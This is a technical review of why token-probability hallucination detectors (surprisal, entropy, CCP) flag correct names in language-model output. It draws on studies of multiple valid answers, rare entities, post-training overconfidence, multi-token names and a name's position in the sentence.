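| Model | Accuracy with one valid answer | AUROC, one valid answer | AUROC, several valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69% | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69% | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 65% | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95% | 0.72 | 0.63 |

When a question had several valid answers, the scores of correct answers rose towards those of wrong ones, as the account predicts. For the two most accurate models, the detector lost much of its advantage over chance. Mean token entropy followed the same pattern, dropping from 0.74 to 0.60 for GPT-4.1.

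Two of the smaller models hardly changed. *Why Don't You Know?* suggests that they may have learned only one valid answer and return it consistently, while a larger model has learned several and spreads its probability over them. If so, better knowledge would produce more false alarms. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it by sampling many answers from each model and counting the different correct ones. The GPT-4.1 figures are also imprecise, because the model gave only 28 wrong answers to the single-answer questions and 44 to the others. The drop for Llama-3.3-70B is twice as large as GPT-4.1's and is based on more wrong answers (62 and 83), so it is much less likely to be due to chance.

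Yang, Yoo and Lee (2024) examined the probabilities themselves in *MAQA*, a dataset of questions that ask for a complete list, such as the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. On its factual questions, the highest probability at a correct answer fell as the number of right answers rose, but the sum of the top five probabilities stayed about the same. The leading candidates were therefore sharing a roughly constant total, as the account requires, whereas a general loss of confidence would have moved probability away from them.

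Entropy was still somewhat informative, with an average AUROC over six open models of 0.75 on single-answer factual questions and 0.68 on the lists, although the two sets contained different questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that models prioritize a few tokens even when many would be correct. They also found that detection improved when they asked for the more probable and common answers first, especially for questions with many right answers. This instruction rules out most of the equally correct orders, so less of the remaining entropy comes from the choice of order.

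### When several answers don't lower the probability

A question with many acceptable answers won't necessarily cause a false alarm, because the model must also give those answers substantial probability. *Why Don't You Know?* includes a third version of each question with a crucial detail missing, such as "When was that building constructed?" The models asked for clarification at most 3.5% of the time. Otherwise they answered based on one interpretation, and those answers had lower uncertainty scores than wrong answers to clear questions.

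Yang and colleagues found a similar contrast with Llama3-8B. The AUROC of its highest token probability was 0.82 on single-answer questions and 0.70 on MAQA's factual lists. On AmbigQA, where several answers arise from unclear questions, it fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) report a far larger effect, with detectors close to chance on ambiguous questions. The size of the effect evidently depends on the type of ambiguity.

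Differences in wording can't fully explain the false alarms either. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so "St. Petersburg" and "Saint Petersburg" should count as one answer, but its AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B still fell from 0.85 to 0.65 on the matched questions. Grouping by meaning still separates different true answers, and *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) likewise finds that methods of this type get worse when a question has several valid answers.

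### From short answers to running text

All of these tests use short answers. For running text, Fadeeva and colleagues had four models write English biographies and scored each claim with the probabilities of the model that wrote it. The probability of the claim's words gave AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.64, below the 0.72 to 0.81 in the table above for single-answer questions. This is the expected direction, but the comparison is less direct because the models, labels and units of text were different.

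*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* reports that token entropy reached an AUROC of 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.74 for Llama-3.3-70B on long answers, about as good as the results for some single-answer questions. Token entropy can therefore be informative on open-ended text, but it still missed most errors. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it caught only 29% of them for the 8B model and 37% for the 70B model.

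The 70-billion-parameter Llama3 and the 8-billion one had almost equal AUROCs on HalluEntity, although the larger model should have done worse if larger models spread their probability over more true names. The larger model should also recognise more of the names that GPT-3.5 wrote, which may have offset this effect. The published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

A fairer test would compare different facts within the same biographies. A person has one date of birth but may have worked on dozens of films, so correct film titles should cause more false alarms than correct birth dates, at least for people the model knows well. HalluEntity contains labeled examples of both kinds of fact, so it could be used for this test.

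## Do rare names deserve the uncertainty they receive?

Even when only one name is correct, a model may give it a low probability because the name is rare. Some of this uncertainty is warranted, since models make more mistakes about obscure people and places than about famous ones. Whether it is warranted for a particular name depends on what is rare.

### A rare name can be easy to predict

A name can be rare in text overall, or it can be unlikely in one particular context. Surprisal measures only the second, but one can write it in terms of both. For a name $x$ in a context $c$,

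$$-\ln p(x \mid c) = -\ln p(x) \; - \; \ln \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x)}$$

The first term depends on how common the name is in general. The second, known as *pointwise mutual information*, measures how much the context raises the name's probability. If the context raises it enough, the name's overall rarity no longer matters. The figures below are assumed, and each name is a single token:

| Name | Overall frequency | Surprisal without context (nats) | Context | Probability in context | Surprisal in context (nats) |
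|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulm | 1 in 10 million | 16.1 | "Albert Einstein was born in the city of" | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| London | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | "She once spent a summer in" | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Ulm is a thousand times rarer than London, yet a detector with a threshold of 2.0 nats would flag London and not Ulm. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite, describing "born in 1879 in Ulm" as a correct claim about Einstein that token scores penalise because its words are improbable. The words are improbable in isolation, but a model trained on many accounts of Einstein's life should predict them easily after his name.

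Without context, a name's fame is strongly related to the probability a model gives it. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) measured the probability that 22 open models gave to names without a preceding question. This probability had an average correlation of 0.70 with the names' Wikipedia page views. A detector, however, scores names inside sentences, where the correlation may differ.

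Whether the model has learned a fact depends mostly on how often the training text mentioned the name together with the subject of the sentence. Ulm is a rare name in a common pairing. Chicago is a common name, but few texts may mention it as the birthplace of a particular minor basketball player, so the model may have had little chance to learn that fact.

### When a low probability is justified

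Suppose a model names the birthplaces of 100 little-known people. It gives each city a probability of 0.5, and 50 of the cities are right, so the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. But every city has a surprisal of 0.69 nats, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags all 100. The flags on the 50 correct cities are false alarms despite the calibration. In the list of films, by contrast, a low probability came with almost no risk of error.

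Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, examined which facts models get wrong. They asked for the directors of 10,964 films, the performers of 2,157 songs and the birthplaces of 13,309 basketball players. Six models answered the questions on films and songs, and three of them those on basketball. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so they used Wikipedia as a substitute. They measured a name's popularity by the number of language editions with a page about it, and the strength of a pairing by the number of articles that mention both names. These are the medians for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5):

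| | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of the true answer, when ChatGPT was right | 28 | 64 | 132 |
| Popularity of the true answer, when ChatGPT was wrong | 21 | 31.5 | 75 |
| Articles with subject and true answer, when right | 9 | 17 | 3 |
| Articles with subject and true answer, when wrong | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| Popularity of the wrong answer it gave | 5 | 39 | 186 |

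The facts that ChatGPT missed involved less popular answers and weaker pairings, meaning that fewer articles mentioned the question's subject and the answer together. Ni and colleagues then separated the two influences statistically. On the film questions, for Llama-3-8B, ChatGPT and two Qwen models, accuracy rose with the film's popularity and with the strength of the pairing (correlations of 0.08 to 0.32). With those two held constant, the director's own popularity made almost no difference (−0.04 to 0), so an obscure director was about as easy to name as a famous one.

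The last row of the table shows that a rare name isn't always a warning sign. ChatGPT's wrong film directors were typically much more obscure than its correct ones, with a median of 5 language editions versus 28, but its wrong birthplaces were more famous than its correct ones. A detector that flagged rare names would have had some success with directors but been misleading for birthplaces.

To build training data for a detector, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-14B, an open model, write biographies and gave each claim an uncertainty between 0 and 1. The average was 0.48 for people whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 10,000 views a month (tail entities) and 0.16 for those whose pages had more than 100,000 (head entities). These averages cover everything the model wrote about each person, including common words such as a nationality.

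The uncertainty doesn't come from token probabilities. Qwen3-14B first wrote one text by always choosing the most probable token, and then 20 more with random draws. Another language model split the first text into claims and judged whether each of the 20 supported a claim, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The label is the share of contradictions among the texts that took a position:

$$u = \frac{n_{\text{contradict}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{contradict}}}$$

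If six texts support a claim, four contradict it and ten leave it out, the label is 4/(6 + 4), or 0.4. Because omissions don't count, a true film title doesn't become more uncertain when the other texts list different films. The gap between 0.48 and 0.16 therefore comes mainly from texts that disagree about the same fact, such as where someone was born, and readers ought to be suspicious of a claim when texts disagree in this way.

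The label still measures consistency, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times gets a label of 0. To see how well the labels matched the facts, five annotators checked 2,000 claims from the whole dataset, which also includes answers to questions on many topics. The error rate rose from 5.8% among the most consistent claims to 87.6% among the least consistent. Most of the uncertainty was deserved, but 22.3% of the claims with high uncertainty were correct. Zhang and colleagues attribute about nine in ten of these to real disagreement between the sampled texts, meaning the model was unsure of something true. They don't give the share for little-known people alone.

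### Do correct rare answers also look uncertain?

A higher error rate for obscure facts would lower the average confidence in them even if the model were always confident when it was right. Testing whether rarity itself affects confidence therefore requires looking at correct answers separately. Ni and colleagues did this, measuring confidence as the mean probability of the answer's tokens. The table shows the correlation between confidence and the strength of the pairing, with the popularity of both names held constant. Each range covers all the models tested.

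| | Films | Songs | Basketball players |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.17 to 0.60 | 0.36 to 0.61 | −0.04 to 0.19 |
| Correct answers only | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.01 to 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.18 |
| Wrong answers only | 0.18 to 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.66 | −0.10 to 0.04 |

Among correct answers about films and songs, those with weaker pairings received lower confidence, so rarity can make a correct name look doubtful. The effect was modest, and for most models it was much smaller than the correlation over all answers. Much of that overall correlation arises because correct answers tend to have both strong pairings and high confidence.

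The correlations may understate the effect on very obscure names. Ni and colleagues point out that most correct answers were popular and had high confidence, which leaves little variation to measure. A few correct but obscure answers could have much lower confidence without changing the correlation much. The average confidence for correct answers at each level of popularity would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't report it.

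For running text, the evidence is less direct. Zhang and colleagues tested token entropy on the claims that their annotators had checked, 18.6% of which were wrong. Discarding the fifth with the highest entropy lowered the error rate among the rest to 15.2%. About 32% of the discarded claims were therefore wrong, more than the 18.6% expected from random selection, but the other 68% were correct. It is unknown how many of those correct claims concerned rare names.

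### Larger models predict names better

The uncertainty a name receives also depends on the model. Oh and Schuler (December 2022) found this in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, a study of how people read. People tend to slow down at words with high surprisal, so researchers use language models to predict reading times. Oh and Schuler did this with 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, using reading times from ten stories and 67 newspaper editorials.

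Within each model family, larger models predicted reading times less well, and named entities contributed most to the decline. People slow down at names, but the larger models gave names such low surprisal that the predicted reading times were too short. The same was true of other nouns and adjectives. On these words, the largest model's average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits (1.4 nats) below the smallest model's, which means it gave them about four times the probability. The difference over all words was smaller.

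Surprisal falls more for names than for prepositions as models get larger, but names don't necessarily have the lower surprisal in a large model. One reason for the larger drop is that many names have several tokens, and a large model easily predicts "Presley" after "Elvis". The study suggests that a larger model would raise fewer false alarms on correct names at a fixed threshold. People wrote the stories and editorials, so the study didn't test names invented by a model. It doesn't show whether false names would also get lower scores, and larger models did no better on HalluEntity.

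Later research has mostly supported the finding for English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study by Oh and others that traced the poorer fit to rare words, which large models predict more accurately than people do. A 2025 follow-up found the same decline in models trained without the test passages, so the models hadn't simply memorised them. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiments with Chinese, larger models predicted reading times better for a detective novel but worse for news reports. These experiments concern reading times in general, so they don't show whether names are also easier for large Chinese models to predict.

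### Familiar names can be wrong and confident

Low surprisal doesn't guarantee truth either. In the study by Ni and colleagues, wrong answers had a mean token probability of 0.765, averaged over the models and datasets. About 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the topic, were more popular than the true answer. Between 20% and 40% appeared with the entity in the question in more articles than the true answer did. For example, a model may name a film's producer instead of its director.

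For films and songs, all six models were more confident in a wrong answer when it was more strongly paired with the subject (see the last row of the correlation table). The pattern was absent for basketball players, perhaps because so few articles mention a player together with any city. ChatGPT seems to have defaulted to a few famous cities for these questions, since only 13% of its wrong answers were distinct. Ni and colleagues stress that these correlations don't prove that popularity causes the confidence.

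Abdallah and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of popularity with multiple-choice questions. They took 12,210 questions, had GPT-4o suggest 20 wrong answers to each, and selected three according to Wikipedia page views. This let them vary the popularity of the wrong options while keeping the question and correct answer the same. Accuracy fell from 0.45 when models chose a low-popularity option to 0.03 when they chose a very popular one, while confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59.

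The design of the test accounts for most of this fall. The detailed breakdown comes from a version called the "popular trap", in which all three wrong options are more popular than the correct one. The most popular option, which has a score of 1 by definition, is therefore always wrong. A choice with a score above 0.7 can be correct only if all four options are about equally popular, which is uncommon. Someone guessing at random would also be wrong nearly every time they picked a very popular option.

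The steady confidence is more informative, because the design does not guarantee it. The models were about as confident in popular options that were almost always wrong as in obscure options that were right nearly half the time. But confidence here means the probability of the letter A, B, C or D, not of the tokens in the name, so the result may not apply to names in running text.

A better test of the pull of popularity is to compare accuracy on the same questions with different wrong options:

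| Wrong options | 22 open models | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| All more popular than the correct answer | 43.8% | 58.7% | 55.4% |
| All less popular than the correct answer | 43.3% | 67.3% | 64.6% |

The first column averages four datasets, and the other two use only MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions. For the open models, popular wrong options made no difference on average. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that famous names may be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question, which could hide a tendency to choose them. Claude and Gemini scored 6 to 7 percentage points lower with popular wrong options than with random ones. This is fair evidence that popular names can mislead a model, but the effect is far smaller than one would expect from a fall from 0.45 to 0.03.

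### Post-training makes wrong names look certain

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. The first produces a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text. The second, *post-training*, teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counted wrong answers whose tokens had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95, which is a mean surprisal of at most about 0.05 nats. No detector with a reasonable threshold would flag these answers.

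The base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors each, and the post-trained versions made between 560 and 2,061, an increase of 10-fold to 35-fold. Part of the increase came from the chat format in which post-trained models normally receive questions. When Huang and colleagues removed this format from three of the models, those models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions.

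The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. For Qwen3-8B, one table shows a rise from 50 confident errors to 1,768, and others show a rise from 92 to 924. The tables also differ on whether post-training lowered or raised overall accuracy, but they all show that confident errors became at least ten times as common in every model.

Confident correct answers also became more common, but to a lesser extent. For Mistral-7B, the share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose from 4% to 25% in the main table and from 1% to 15% in the breakdown by dataset. Low surprisal was still a good sign of a correct answer, but a much less reliable one than in the base model.

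Huang and colleagues also followed a version of Llama-3.1-8B through the stages of post-training. The average entropy at the first token of its answers fell from 3.6 nats in the base model to 1.9 after the last stage. Over the same stages, the share of questions with a confident correct answer rose from 6% to 25%, and the share with a confident wrong answer rose from 0.3% to 3.8%. Post-training therefore lowers the scores of both true and false names. A detector with a fixed threshold would raise fewer false alarms and miss more errors.

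The confident errors were most frequent on questions about fairly obscure subjects, with between 10 and 10,000 Wikipedia page views a month, where a model should be least certain. When the researchers drew ten new answers to each of these questions, 68% of the errors recurred with the same false name. Labels based on disagreement, like those of Zhang and colleagues, would mark such errors as certain. The average of 0.48 for tail entities may therefore understate how often a model is wrong about them.

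### Does the score ignore truth?

The uncertainty that rare names receive is partly related to whether they are correct. On the short questions used by Ni and colleagues, mean token probability had an average AUROC of 0.84, so correct answers usually scored higher than wrong ones. When the researchers trained a small classifier on both this probability and the strength of the pairing, the AUROC rose to 0.88. The classifier did better because answers with weak pairings were wrong more often than their confidence implied, so rare answers to these questions deserved somewhat more uncertainty than they received.

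However, this comparison favours the classifier. If no Wikipedia article mentions a film together with its supposed director, the answer is probably wrong whatever the model's confidence, so counting articles comes close to looking the answer up. The count is also of little use for judging a true fact that Wikipedia doesn't cover.

"Regardless of truth" fits the HalluEntity biographies better, since surprisal was barely better than chance at separating true names from false ones there. But rarity is only part of the reason, because competing true statements and wordings also raise the scores. When a name gets a high score because the model has learned little about the fact, the score is reasonable for such names as a group, even though many of them will be true. The model's probabilities can separate the true names from the rest only to the extent that it has learned something about each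 fact.

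## How do a name's length and its place in the sentence change its score?

Most of the examples so far treated a name as one token. Many names have several tokens, and a detector has to combine the tokens' scores into one. Whether it flags the name can depend on how it combines them and where the name appears in the sentence, even when the model's confidence in the fact is the same.

### Most of the doubt is in the first token

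Suppose a model writes "Pacino" as two tokens, "Pac" and "ino". Choosing "Pac" rules out almost every other name, and "ino" only completes the spelling, so most of the surprisal falls on "Pac".

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in about 180 million words of two, three or four tokens, taken from the output of their five reasoning models. They used four measures of certainty, including entropy and the probability of the most likely token. On all four, later tokens were more certain on average than the first, for every model and word length. The table gives the mean entropy in nats, calculated from the 20 most probable candidates:

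| Token | Two-token words | Three-token words | Four-token words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 3 | | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 4 | | | 0.06 |

Nearly all the drop comes at the second token. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the first token helps select the word and the others complete its spelling or grammatical form, although they did not control for the words' contexts. The models were solving competition mathematics problems and answering science questions, so few of these words are likely to be names.

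If the later tokens of a word mostly complete its spelling, a detector might work better without them. Zhou and colleagues tried this by keeping only the first token of each multi-token word or number and averaging certainty over the remaining tokens in the response. This helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question in only six to eight of 15 model-dataset combinations, depending on the measure. The average gain in AUROC was at most 0.003, with small improvements on the mathematics problems and small losses on the science questions.

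That result is weak evidence about names. The later tokens of two- to four-token words made up less than 4% of all the text (the test also removed later tokens of numbers), so dropping them could hardly change the average for a whole response. But when the detector averages over a four-token name, three quarters of the tokens are later tokens.

The first token also doesn't always settle which name follows. "Robert" can lead to De Niro or Redford, so there may be more uncertainty at the surname. If the next token is equally likely to be "London" or "San", and "San" is equally likely to lead to "Francisco" or "Diego", the entropy is 0.69 nats at the first token but 1.04 nats over the three cities.

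Clark, Oh and Schuler (2025) measured this difference for single words in *How Well Does First-Token Entropy Approximate Word Entropy as a Psycholinguistic Predictor?* At each point in a set of stories, they had a small GPT-2 model generate 512 possible next words and averaged the words' total surprisal to estimate word entropy. This estimate was consistently higher than first-token entropy, and the relative gap was larger for nouns and adjectives than for prepositions. A detector that uses only first-token entropy therefore underestimates the model's uncertainty about the whole word, particularly for nouns and adjectives.

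### Four ways to score a name

A detector can add up the token surprisals, average them, take the largest, or use only the first. The probabilities here are assumed:

| Name | Token probabilities | Sum | Mean | Maximum | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.10 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Four tokens, doubt at the start | 0.10, 0.95, 0.99, 0.99 | 2.37 | 0.59 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Common first name, doubtful surname | 0.60, 0.10 | 2.81 | 1.41 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
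| Long title, some doubt throughout | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 2.77 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

With a threshold of 2.0 nats, the sum flags all four names, and the mean flags only the one-token name. The maximum flags every name except the long title, and the first-token rule flags the top two.

The sum is the surprisal of the name as a whole:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t = -\ln \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_t$$

The one-token name has a probability of 0.10 and the four-token name in the second row has a probability of 0.093, so their sums are almost the same. The mean makes the shorter name look about four times as doubtful, only because it has no easily predicted tokens to lower its average.

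Averaging a name's score over its tokens penalises names with few tokens. These tend to be familiar names, since tokenisers usually give frequent strings their own token and split rare names into pieces. A correct "London" can therefore be flagged as uncertain while an invented five-token surname is not. Models also split names differently, so two models that give a name the same total probability can give it different average scores.

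Summing token scores penalises long names because every token adds to the total. Taking the maximum penalises any name with one surprising token, and a longer name has more tokens that could be surprising. The first-token rule penalises names at points where many different names could begin, but it misses uncertainty about a surname that follows a common first name.

Researchers use all of these rules. Yeh and colleagues average the token scores in each entity, while *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* takes the highest. The two studies also use different texts and labels, so the AUROC of 0.73 for entropy in the latter isn't directly comparable with the 0.57 on HalluEntity.

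*The First Token Knows* (2026) proposes a first-token score for short answers. It skips spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:", takes the entropy $H$ over the 100 most probable candidates for the first meaningful token, and rescales it:

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}$$

The result is 1 when one candidate has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The five De Niro films from the first example have an entropy of 1.24 nats, so they would score 0.73, even though every title is correct.

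### Does length distort real scores?

The arithmetic implies opposite length biases for the sum and the mean. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, found both in whole outputs from Llama-3.1-8B. On translation, summarisation and mathematics tasks, summed surprisal rose with output length, while perplexity and mean entropy fell. Translation quality was almost unrelated to length, so the trends on that task came mostly from the scoring rule.

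Their correction fits a straight line to predict the score from the length, then subtracts the prediction from the score. For names, this would mean comparing a four-token name with other four-token names. The experiments cover whole outputs, and a line fitted to those might not suit names, whose lengths vary much less.

A length bias can also make a detector look better than it is. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) tested answer length as an uncertainty score. Length did well when the correctness labels came from measures of overlap or similarity with a reference answer, many of which depend on length themselves. It ranked last when the labels came from a language model, whose judgements agreed better with those of humans.

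HalluEntity could have a related problem, because its wrong units are longer on average than its correct ones. Summed surprisal would flag some of the wrong units just because they are long. Averaging removes that advantage but may overcorrect, since a long false name can have a low mean. Sum and mean would be easy to compare on this dataset, and the comparison should be made separately for each unit length.

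Fadeeva and colleagues' results for claims in biographies suggest that the choice of rule matters little. The AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.64 mentioned earlier are for the product of the token probabilities, which ranks claims in the same order as the sum of surprisals. Perplexity reached 0.53 to 0.61 and the maximum entropy 0.53 to 0.63. The differences for any one model were within the reported margins of error. In preliminary tests, however, the maximum entropy did noticeably better than the average. A claim includes many words that are easy to predict, so averaging dilutes the signal from its doubtful tokens even more than in a name.

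The LessWrong post *False positives in entity level hallucination detection* describes complex entities of several tokens as particularly prone to false alarms, although averaging should lower their scores. This is probably because long and short units tend to be different kinds of text. Many short units are prepositions and pronouns, which score low anyway, while long units are more often titles and full names, which appear where many continuations are possible. The observation therefore doesn't settle whether a long name scores lower than an equally unpredictable short one.

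### Do false names start differently from true ones?

If models were more uncertain at the start of false names than at the start of true ones, a detector could focus on first tokens. The most relevant evidence is in Snel and Oh (2025), *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*. They used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses to question-answering, summarisation and data-to-text tasks, in which annotators marked the hallucinated passages, or *spans*. They recomputed the token probabilities for four open chat models, which each had between 1,395 and 1,953 hallucinated spans, with a median length of six to eight tokens.

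They compared the tokens at each position in these spans with all non-hallucinated tokens. For the first token of a span, entropy and perplexity had AUROCs close to 0.8 in every model. For later tokens, every score they tried had an AUROC only slightly above 0.5. Once a model had begun a false statement, it continued with about the same certainty as in the rest of its text. The average over a seven-token span therefore combines one informative token with six that are hard to distinguish from non-hallucinated tokens.

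This explains how averaging can hide a false name, but it doesn't show that the first token separates false names from true ones. The comparison group contains every correct token, including prepositions and the ends of words. Suppose that 40% of the correct tokens begin a name or some other phrase with many possible continuations, and that these always score higher than the remaining 60%. Suppose also that false spans begin with exactly the same scores as true phrases. The first token of a false span then outscores the 60% every time and the 40% half of the time:

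$$\text{AUROC} = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.80$$

A score that can't distinguish a true name from a false one would reach the same AUROC as in the experiment. The percentages are invented, and real first tokens may well contain some information about truth, but an AUROC of 0.8 against all correct tokens can't show whether they do.

As a control, Snel and Oh took correct tokens from responses without hallucinations, and from the text before the first hallucination in other responses, and grouped them by their position in the response. These tokens showed no comparable drop in probability at the first position of the sequence. This rules out the possibility that any sequence of tokens would show the same pattern when counted from its beginning.

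However, the third token of a response may be the start of a name, the end of one or a comma. Grouping by position in the response mixes these, so the control doesn't show whether a correct name also has high entropy at its first token. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it often does, since they found the same drop after the first token in ordinary words, without considering whether the text was correct. To isolate the effect of truth, one would compare the first tokens of false names with those of true names of the same type and length.

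The first token's AUROC also varied widely when Snel and Oh calculated it separately for each response. They had to exclude the first generated token of each response from the control, because its scores differed from those of later tokens whether or not it was hallucinated. High uncertainty on a first token is evidently not specific to errors.

Some false names have a high probability even at the first token. The confident errors that Huang and colleagues counted had a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. If such an answer has four tokens, the product of their probabilities is at least $0.95^4$, or about 0.81, so every token has a probability of at least 0.81. The maximum and first-token rules would miss these errors too, at any threshold that leaves most true names unflagged.

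### Surprisal falls along the sentence while errors rise

Like a long name, a sentence is most open at its beginning, and each word narrows what can follow. A model could start a sentence in a biography with "He", the subject's name, "In 1995" or "After", and any of these could lead to a true statement. After "He was born in the city of", only a city will fit.

Errors show the opposite pattern, becoming more common towards the end of a sentence. In HalluEntity, Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words of sentences were hallucinated, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. English sentences tend to begin with the subject and end with new information, such as a place, a date or an award. The labelling rules widen the gap, because pronouns always count as true and often come first.

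Surprisal reflects how many ways a sentence could continue rather than whether its content is wrong. Its false-positive rate fell from the beginning of the sentence to the end, while its false-negative rate (the share of wrong units it missed) rose. The plot gives no exact figures, so the size of these changes is unclear. In one biography, surprisal was higher on "Fernandinho began" at the start of a sentence than on "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" at the end, where the hallucinated content was. The subject's name was hardly in doubt, but the sentence could also have begun with "He" or a date, which raised the name's surprisal.

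Yeh and colleagues describe the later words as a case of overconfidence. Part of the low surprisal arises because the score takes the earlier text as given, whether or not it is true. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.1 to the footballer having joined a Ukrainian club, and 0.8 to the club being Shakhtar Donetsk if it was Ukrainian. Treat each name as one token:

| Sentence | Surprisal of "Ukrainian" (nats) | Surprisal of "Shakhtar Donetsk" (nats) |
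|---|---|---|
| He joined the Ukrainian club Shakhtar Donetsk | 2.30 | 0.22 |
| He joined Shakhtar Donetsk | | 2.53 |

The model is equally uncertain about the transfer in both versions. In the shorter one, all of that uncertainty is on the club's name, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. In the longer one, most of it is on "Ukrainian", which comes before the club's name. With a threshold of 2.0 nats, the detector flags the club's name in the shorter version and "Ukrainian" in the longer one.

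The same calculation applies to true and false transfers, which is why false alarms fall and misses rise together. A true name near the end of a sentence benefits from the clues before it. A false name benefits as well if the earlier words point towards it, even when those words are wrong. (Focus, the keyword-based score, counters this by passing on uncertainty from earlier words, so it misses fewer errors late in the sentence but raises more false alarms there.)

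The mismatch makes flags least useful where surprisal produces most of its false alarms. Suppose a detector is twice as likely to flag a wrong word as a correct one, wherever the word appears in the sentence. About 17% of its flags would be right if the error rate were 9%, compared with about 53% if it were 36%. A single threshold for the whole sentence flags too many words at the beginning and too few at the end.

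Position alone can compete with surprisal as a way to detect errors. A rule that flagged the last six words of every sentence would have a precision of 36%. The error rate over all words isn't published, but the rates for named entities and other words suggest roughly 22%, so the rule would be right about 1.6 times as often as random flagging. Surprisal had a precision of 18% on HalluEntity, which was 1.2 times the base rate there. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because one counts words and the other counts text units, and the rules would catch different shares of the errors. They still suggest that position contains information that surprisal doesn't capture.

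Position may also have lowered surprisal's overall AUROC, which compares words across positions. Correct words at the start of a sentence get high scores, and wrong words at the end get low ones. Within the last six words, surprisal might separate true from false units better than its overall AUROC of 0.57 suggests. Mixing names with function words probably raises the overall AUROC, as noted earlier, and we can't tell which effect is larger without separate results for names at each position.

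### Detectors weaken as a biography goes on

Detection also changes over the course of a text. Fadeeva and colleagues used biographies of 100 famous people, each at most 256 tokens long, and calculated AUROC for the claims in the first two sentences, the first five and the full text. Every method, including surprisal, entropy and claim-conditioned probability, became less accurate as they included more sentences. The larger groups still contain the opening sentences, so the decline for the later sentences alone must be steeper than these results show.

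They suggest that models begin with well-known, reliable facts and then have to produce more complex and less reliable statements. They show that one model, Vicuna 13b, became less accurate as the text went on. But a higher error rate doesn't by itself lower AUROC, so the scores of true and false claims must also overlap more in the later sentences.

Competition between true statements could produce that overlap. A biography usually opens with a date of birth, a nationality and a profession, then moves on to films, awards and colleagues, where many different names would be true. True claims would then get higher scores later in the text, closer to those of false claims. Errors that build on earlier errors could also produce the overlap, by lowering the scores of false claims. The AUROCs alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the average scores of true and false claims in each sentence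 could. The scores of true claims should rise through the biography if competition is responsible, and the scores of false claims should fall if earlier errors are.

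## Can corrected token probabilities stop the false alarms?

Surprisal combines doubt about a fact with doubt about what to mention next and how to word it. Several methods still use token probabilities but are designed to remove the last two kinds of doubt. Yeh and colleagues tested three of them on HalluEntity. Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) compares the meanings of the alternative words, SAR gives more weight to words that matter for the sentence's meaning, and Focus scores only keywords. SAR and Focus clearly beat plain surprisal, but even Focus, the best of the three, flagged many correct names.

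### Discarding unrelated alternatives

CCP, the corrected score from Fadeeva and colleagues, relies on an *entailment model*, a small language model that classifies whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

To score "Heat" in "He appeared in Heat", the program takes the ten most probable words at that position and substitutes each one for "Heat". The entailment model compares every new version with the original. A word that preserves the meaning counts as another wording, and a word that contradicts the original counts as a rival value. A neutral word belongs to some other claim, so the program discards it. If $E$ contains the written word and its other wordings, and $C$ contains its rivals, then

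$$\text{CCP}(x_t) = \frac{\sum_{v \in E} p(v \mid x_{<t})}{\sum_{v \in E} p(v \mid x_{<t}) + \sum_{v \in C} p(v \mid x_{<t})}$$

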